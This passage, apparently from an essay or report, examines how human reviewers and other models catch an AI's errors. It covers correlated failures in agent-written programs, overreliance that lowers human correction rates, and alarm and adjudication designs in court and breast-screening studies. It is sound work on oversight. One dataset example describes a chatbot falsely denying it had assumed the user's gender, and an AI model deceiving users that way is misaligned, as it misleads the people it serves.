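Reviewers can't safely assume that errors are independent when errors are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail. Showing directly that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs. An organization whose AI seldom errs has a milder form of this problem. It will see too few errors to tell whether its reviewers share them, though planting errors can help.

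### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Five agent systems, running various models, wrote the programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different systems often failed on exactly the same inputs.

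Geometry was again the main problem. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If three points lie almost on a straight line, for example, the circle through them is enormous.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs shared a mistake.

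Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than programming language or prompt wording. An organization that uses one AI to check another therefore has reason to pick a different model instead of giving the same model new instructions.

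### Giving readers different questions

People may respond better than models to new instructions. In perspective-based reading, inspectors look for defects in a software document from different points of view, such as those of a user, a tester and a designer. The inspector taking the user's view also uses the document to describe how someone would use the system, the tester uses it to work out test cases, and the designer uses it to sketch a design.

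Inspectors reading from different perspectives can notice different gaps in the same requirement. Suppose a library's requirements say, "The system sends a reminder before a loan is due." The inspector reading as a user might ask what happens if the borrower has already returned the book. The one reading as a tester can't write a test without knowing how many days before the due date to send the reminder. The one reading as a designer needs to know where the system will get the borrower's address.

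Experiments comparing perspective-based reading with an ordinary checklist have had mixed results. In one, teams found 58% of the defects in software designs with perspective-based reading and 43% with a checklist. In another, with 59 students, individual inspectors found about the same share with each method (69% and 70%). Both results could be right if the perspectives mainly lead people to find different defects, because a team would then find more in total even if no individual did. In a third experiment, the defects that team members found did overlap less when they used perspectives.

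However, in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested the assumption that reading from different perspectives reveals different defects. Their reviewers were graduate students, and they found no significant difference in which defects each perspective covered. Perhaps students told to read as a tester or a designer still notice much the same things because they have had the same training. A real tester would also bring experience. These experiments also used documents written by people, and AI-written documents may have different defects.

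### What should differ, and what it costs

Reviewers can differ from the AI, and from each other, in training, information, method or the question they try to answer. For the translated leaflet, each difference would help reviewers catch some errors but not others.

| What differs | Reviewer | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A pharmacist | An impossible dose | "After meals" instead of "before meals" |
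| Information | Someone with the manufacturer's own English leaflet | Any difference from that leaflet | Errors that the leaflet also contains |
| Method | A translator who turns the English back into German, for comparison with the original | "After meals" instead of "before meals" | "1,500 mg", if they copy it back unchanged |
| Question | A translator told to check every number | The decimal comma | A wrong word elsewhere |

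Job titles are a poor guide to these differences. Two pharmacists from different countries may share every relevant belief about a drug. Two translators may make different errors because only one has the manufacturer's leaflet. An organization should start with the errors its AI makes and ask who would have noticed them. If most of them come from faults in the source material, as with the misprinted emissions report, the organization needs another source to check against more than it needs a reviewer from another profession.

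Giving a reviewer a different question usually costs the least, because it needs only new instructions, but it works only if the reviewer knows enough to answer it. Giving a reviewer separate information may require a subscription or access to confidential records. Hiring people with different training usually costs the most, and qualified people may be scarce. Face examiners told Phillips and colleagues that they were willing to compare only 20 pairs in three months, so adding a second or third examiner to every case would be expensive.

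Hiring a reviewer from a different profession may still be better value than hiring a second one from the same profession. Suppose an AI and a translator each estimate how many minutes a technical manual will take to read. Their errors each have variance σ² and correlate at 0.3, so the error of their average has variance 0.65σ². Adding an equally accurate second translator, whose errors correlate at 0.6 with the first's and 0.3 with the AI's, reduces this to 0.60σ². Adding an equally accurate engineer instead, whose errors correlate at 0.3 with both, reduces it to 0.53σ², which is more than twice the reduction. The engineer would be worth hiring even at double the translator's fee, as long as they really are as accurate.

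Most reviews end in approval or rejection, and reviewers with different expertise can also raise more false alarms in these decisions. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of good leaflets and any of them can block publication, the organization will hold up 14% of good leaflets when the objections are unrelated, but only 5% when the reviewers always object to the same ones. Someone then has to settle the objections, and a translator and a pharmacist may not be able to judge each other's. A practical compromise is to divide the work, so that the pharmacist sees only the doses and warnings and has the final word on them. This saves time, but the pharmacist will miss a dangerous instruction that the software has filed under another heading.

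None of these experiments had people with different expertise review the same output from a current AI. Phillips and colleagues averaged separate ratings, and the N-version experiments compared programs and had no human reviewers. A direct test could give AI-translated leaflets with planted errors to pairs of translators and to pairs made up of a translator and a pharmacist, with the same total time for each pair. Half the pairs would see the AI's translation from the start, and the other half would first write down what they expected the key passages to say. Comparing correction rates and false alarms would show whether different expertise still helps once everyone has seen the AI's translation, and whether it helps enough to justify the pharmacist's fee.

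## When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers

A pharmacist who spots an impossible dose may still make more mistakes than the AI overall. Doctors can also be less accurate than the AI, which on its own outscored every group of doctors in Everett and colleagues' diagnostic trial. A less accurate reviewer can still correct some of the AI's errors, but will also object to many of its right answers, and those objections can do more harm than the corrections do good.

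Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer who can't see its answers gets 80% right, and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 760 | 190 |
| **AI wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree on 230 of the 1,000 questions (23%), and the AI is right on 190 of those (83%). If the reviewer's answer always replaces the AI's, the reviewer corrects 40 of the AI's 50 errors but overturns 190 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

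Adjudication does much better, but it may still not beat the AI alone. The reviewer and the AI are both right on 760 questions, so to pass the AI's total of 950, the adjudicator has to get more than 190 of the 230 disagreements (82.6%) right. An adjudicator who always sided with the AI would get exactly 190. A second reviewer who is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get 184, for a final accuracy of 94.4%, slightly below the AI's 95%.

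If the reviewer and the AI tend to make the same errors, the adjudicator has to be even better. At φ = 0.2, the AI is right in 88% of disagreements, so the adjudicator has to be right in more than 88% of them.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* as the share of items on which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* as the share on which the AI is right and the person is wrong. In the example, these are 4% and 19%. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, would score the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or 99%. A real chooser improves on the AI only if it switches to the person's answer on more opportunity items than risk items.

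The researchers measured both on 3,957 items from eight datasets, using 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an order. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

The committees were right on 62.5% of items and the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%. The researchers picked datasets on which a test model had scored below 70%, which left plenty of errors for people to correct. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the opportunity can't exceed 5%.

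People were a better check on Sonnet than Google's Gemini 3 Flash was. Correctness correlated at φ = 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. The robot orders show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a reviewer. When the orders spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe orders that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

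### What assistance did to corrections

Other people answered the same items with AI help, which came in two forms. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and did not show its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the person to answer the rest.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
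|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5%, 61.7% | 62.5%, 64.5% |
| Correction rate, without and with help | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly moved, while people corrected about two fifths fewer of the model's errors.

In one conversation, a chatbot's answer about eating disorders assumed that the user was male, and it then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged the conversation without help called this deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the denial was truthful, and two of the three people who saw its candidate answers agreed, although the right answer was also on the list. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right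 one only 11% of the time. Hiding which answer the model preferred evidently didn't stop people from choosing it, perhaps because its reasons were the most persuasive.

The smaller questions were meant to give people the parts the model was unsure of. But on a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of those questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each. The assistants also couldn't search the web, but people working alone may have. This could explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a dataset of facts to look up. Still, the correction rate fell with both kinds of help, as it did in the randomized food-choice experiment when people saw the AI's suggestion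 immediately.

The researchers also built software that chose between the human and AI answers for each item, mostly by comparing their confidence. They tested it on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the software averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

Confidence was a poor guide because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. On the unsafe robot orders, one chooser missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgment before showing advice, to preserve more human corrections, but they did not test this.

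### Checking default judgments

AI help had better results in a randomized experiment on debt cases. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side by default. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check whether a claim meets the legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case.

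In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that used GPT-4.1, now an old model, to judge each requirement. The assistant quoted the passage or table it relied on and linked to the page. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

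With the assistant, students' average accuracy across the requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms), and they took 25.9% less time. They scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences could be due to chance.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
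| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt is proven | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

As in the maze experiments, the answers were easier to check than to work out, which probably helped. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching the case file, which averaged about 55 pages. When the question is whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, checking an answer is no easier than working it out.

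Most of the gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer valid cases. For the date of last payment, the published rates imply that students alone wrongly rejected about 42 of 172 valid cases, and students with the assistant about 23. Of the 32 defective cases, students alone caught 29 and students with the assistant 31. Of the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to block the judgment, students alone caught eight and students with the assistant nine. These numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helps people catch serious defects.

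Worledge and colleagues also found some overreliance. Students corrected most of the assistant's errors, but tended to correct slightly fewer than students working without it avoided. The effect on corrections was in the same direction as in Shi and colleagues' study but much smaller, and the gains elsewhere more than made up for it.

The students without AI also reviewed better than the court has. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Careful independent review may not be a realistic alternative to AI help for a court this busy.

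### What two meta-analyses found

The usual way to combine people and AI is to show a person the AI's answer and let them decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

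When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, an AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers.

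Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few studies measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

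Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about independent review, because neither separated reviewers who answered before seeing the AI's output from those who didn't. They also measured average performance, not the correction rate. They do give good reason to doubt that adding a weaker human reviewer to a stronger AI will raise average accuracy.

### Average accuracy or costly errors

An organization that mainly wants reviewers to get more answers right should usually show them the AI's answers. This also saves time if reviewers can check a citation. But if average accuracy is all that matters and the AI alone is more accurate than the AI and reviewers together, the same reasoning favors removing the reviewers. The organization may still need them because the law requires a person to decide or because someone must be accountable for the result. In those cases, showing reviewers the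 AI's answer limits the accuracy lost by keeping them.

The case for independence is that reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors, so a fall in how often they correct those errors matters more than a rise in average accuracy. Shi and colleagues also warn that if the people who judge AI output to train new models repeat a model's errors, training may reward those errors.

Even when missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, independent review may not be worthwhile, because false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught when errors are rare. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 of a robot's plans, of which 100 are unsafe. The AI is right about 95% of both safe and unsafe plans, so it approves five unsafe plans and 9,405 safe ones. An independent reviewer, who is right about 80% of each, can veto any plan the AI approves. The reviewer will stop four of the five unsafe plans, but also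 1,881 safe ones. This review is worthwhile only if letting one unsafe plan through is more than 470 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If a veto needs a second independent reviewer to agree, the pair will stop about three unsafe plans and 376 safe ones, and the threshold falls to about 118 times.

Real reviewers may recognize danger much better than their overall accuracy suggests. Among the robot orders in Shi and colleagues' study, a human veto over Sonnet would have stopped 48 unsafe orders and 15 safe ones. A real household would have far fewer unsafe orders than this test set, so more of the vetoes would be mistaken, but the gap between these figures and the calculation is very large. That gap supports independent review of errors that ordinary experience equips people to notice.

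Whether to show reviewers the AI's answer depends on more than which of them is more accurate. The default is to show it, because reviewers can check it quickly and unaided staff miss serious defects. The case for independent review is stronger when a missed error could injure someone, people can recognize such errors, and the AI's reasons are hard to check.

### Between hiding everything and showing everything

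Many organizations can't afford independent review of every item, or don't want a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI to make the final decision. Three designs keep some of the benefits of independent review.

| Design | What people judge without AI | What a disagreement does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A random share of items | Counts towards an estimate of the AI's accuracy |
| Alarm | Every item, or those with the most at stake | Prompts a second look, but the AI's answer stands unless someone finds evidence against it |
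| Adjudication | Every item, or those with the most at stake | Sends the item to a further judge, who decides |

Sampling is the cheapest, and it lets the organization show reviewers the AI's answers on everything else. But it measures the AI less precisely than one might expect when the reviewers are the weaker judges. On yes-or-no questions with unrelated errors, the AI's accuracy is

(agreement rate − reviewer's error rate) / (reviewer's accuracy − reviewer's error rate)

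In the opening example, the reviewer and the AI agree on 77% of questions, which gives an estimated AI accuracy of (0.77 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 95%. With a sample of 400 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points. It would be about two points if the organization could establish the right answer to every question. A small sample that experts check thoroughly is therefore more useful than a larger one that ordinary reviewers check once.

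If the reviewer and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong, the estimate is misleading as well as imprecise. With a correlation of φ = 0.2 between their errors, they would agree on 80.5% of questions, and the formula would put the AI's accuracy at 101%. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organization already knows the right answers.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis, AI agents found and read the papers and extracted their data. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. The checking agent agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. These results are reassuring, but even a sample of 30 papers with no errors is compatible with an overall error rate of nearly 10%. The researchers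 acknowledge that their audits were small and that models from different companies may make similar errors.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

An alarm helps when the person taking the second look is good at telling the AI's errors from its right answers. In the opening example, the AI is right in 190 disagreements and wrong in 40. To avoid lowering accuracy, that person must be at least 190/40, or 4.75, times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. A second reviewer who is right 80% of the time overturns 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, a ratio of only four. Someone who overturned the AI only on clear evidence might catch half of its 40 errors and wrongly overturn four right answers. Accuracy would then rise to 96.6%, although this person would correct fewer errors than the reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

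A screening clinic in Aberdeen used AI to check the decisions of its human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women whose mammograms were read by two people, as usual. The readers saw the AI's result only after making their final decision. If they had decided not to recall a woman for more tests but the AI flagged her images, the clinic looked at them again.

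The AI raised 1,345 of these alarms. After a second look, the clinic recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that normal screening had found. If the AI had overridden the readers, the clinic would have recalled all 1,345. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through the clinic's usual process for settling disagreements, so another round of human discussion alone might not have found them.

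About 63% of the second looks took 30 seconds or less, although the clinic needed 122 of them to find each extra cancer. The alarms increased the number of readings and discussions by 6% and the number of women recalled by 11.3%. de Vries and colleagues calculate that the clinic could save more time than the alarms added by letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a woman didn't need recalling. Combined with the alarms, this would reduce human readings by up to 31%. They simulated the replacement, so the result doesn't show how readers would behave if they knew that no second person would look.

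It isn't yet known how many cancers both the readers and the AI in the study missed, because those may take years to appear. No alarm sounds when both make the same error. An organization can estimate how often this happens by also thoroughly rechecking a few of the cases where the reviewers and the AI agreed.

### When a further judge decides

Adjudication needs the reviewer's first answer, so the software has to record it before the reviewer can abandon it. Many physicians in the heart-sound experiment abandoned theirs. Berger and colleagues used the existing answers in their ten datasets to simulate a version in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, breaks any tie.

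Adjudication was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. That doesn't make it the safer choice, because it was 11.9 points less accurate than giving advice when the AI was wrong. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. Adjudication was still more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of items, and the second person often confirmed right answers that the first person would have ignored.

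By these figures, the second person was right in about 62% of disagreements, no more often than the AI was. Adjudication therefore seems to have scored about the same as the AI alone, averaged over the ten datasets.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design can beat both the AI and a human majority vote when the AI is only slightly more accurate than the people and their answers aren't closely correlated. These conditions matter because overruling the AI takes two people. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are right is 64% and the chance that both are wrong is 4%, a ratio of 16 to 1. An AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 in its favor, so two people who disagree with it are still more likely to be wrong.

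| Each person's accuracy | Adjudication beats the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

The table assumes that errors are unrelated, but people usually share more errors with one another than with an AI. A better adjudicator changes the result considerably. In the opening example, one who is right on 90% of disagreements would raise final accuracy to 96.7%. Organizations can assign their best people to this role because adjudicators see only the disagreements, although these made up between 22% and 49% of items in the ten datasets.

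British breast screening already uses a similar process, called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women to test what would happen if an AI replaced the second reader. Working in pairs, 22 readers settled the cases that needed arbitration, and they could see what the AI had marked.

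The final decisions were no worse than with two human readers. They caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of the other women, compared with 96.5%. The share of cancers caught looks low because it also counts cancers that appeared up to about three years later. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but total reading time would fall by about 40% if each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

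Arbitration removed nearly 3,900 unnecessary recalls, but it also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Doctors found 52 of those cancers at the next round of screening and another 28 between the two rounds. The AI or the first reader had flagged 34% of the cancers found at the next round, but only 8% remained flagged after arbitration.

The arbitrators weren't necessarily careless. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI was right to recommend recall but had marked the wrong place. In others, the cancer may have been too faint for a person to recognize. If an AI can detect something that people can't, human adjudicators will tend to discard the answers in which it is better than they are. A clinic that kept a record of the overruled answers could at least find out later which ones were right, and learn when its adjudicators should give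 the AI more weight.
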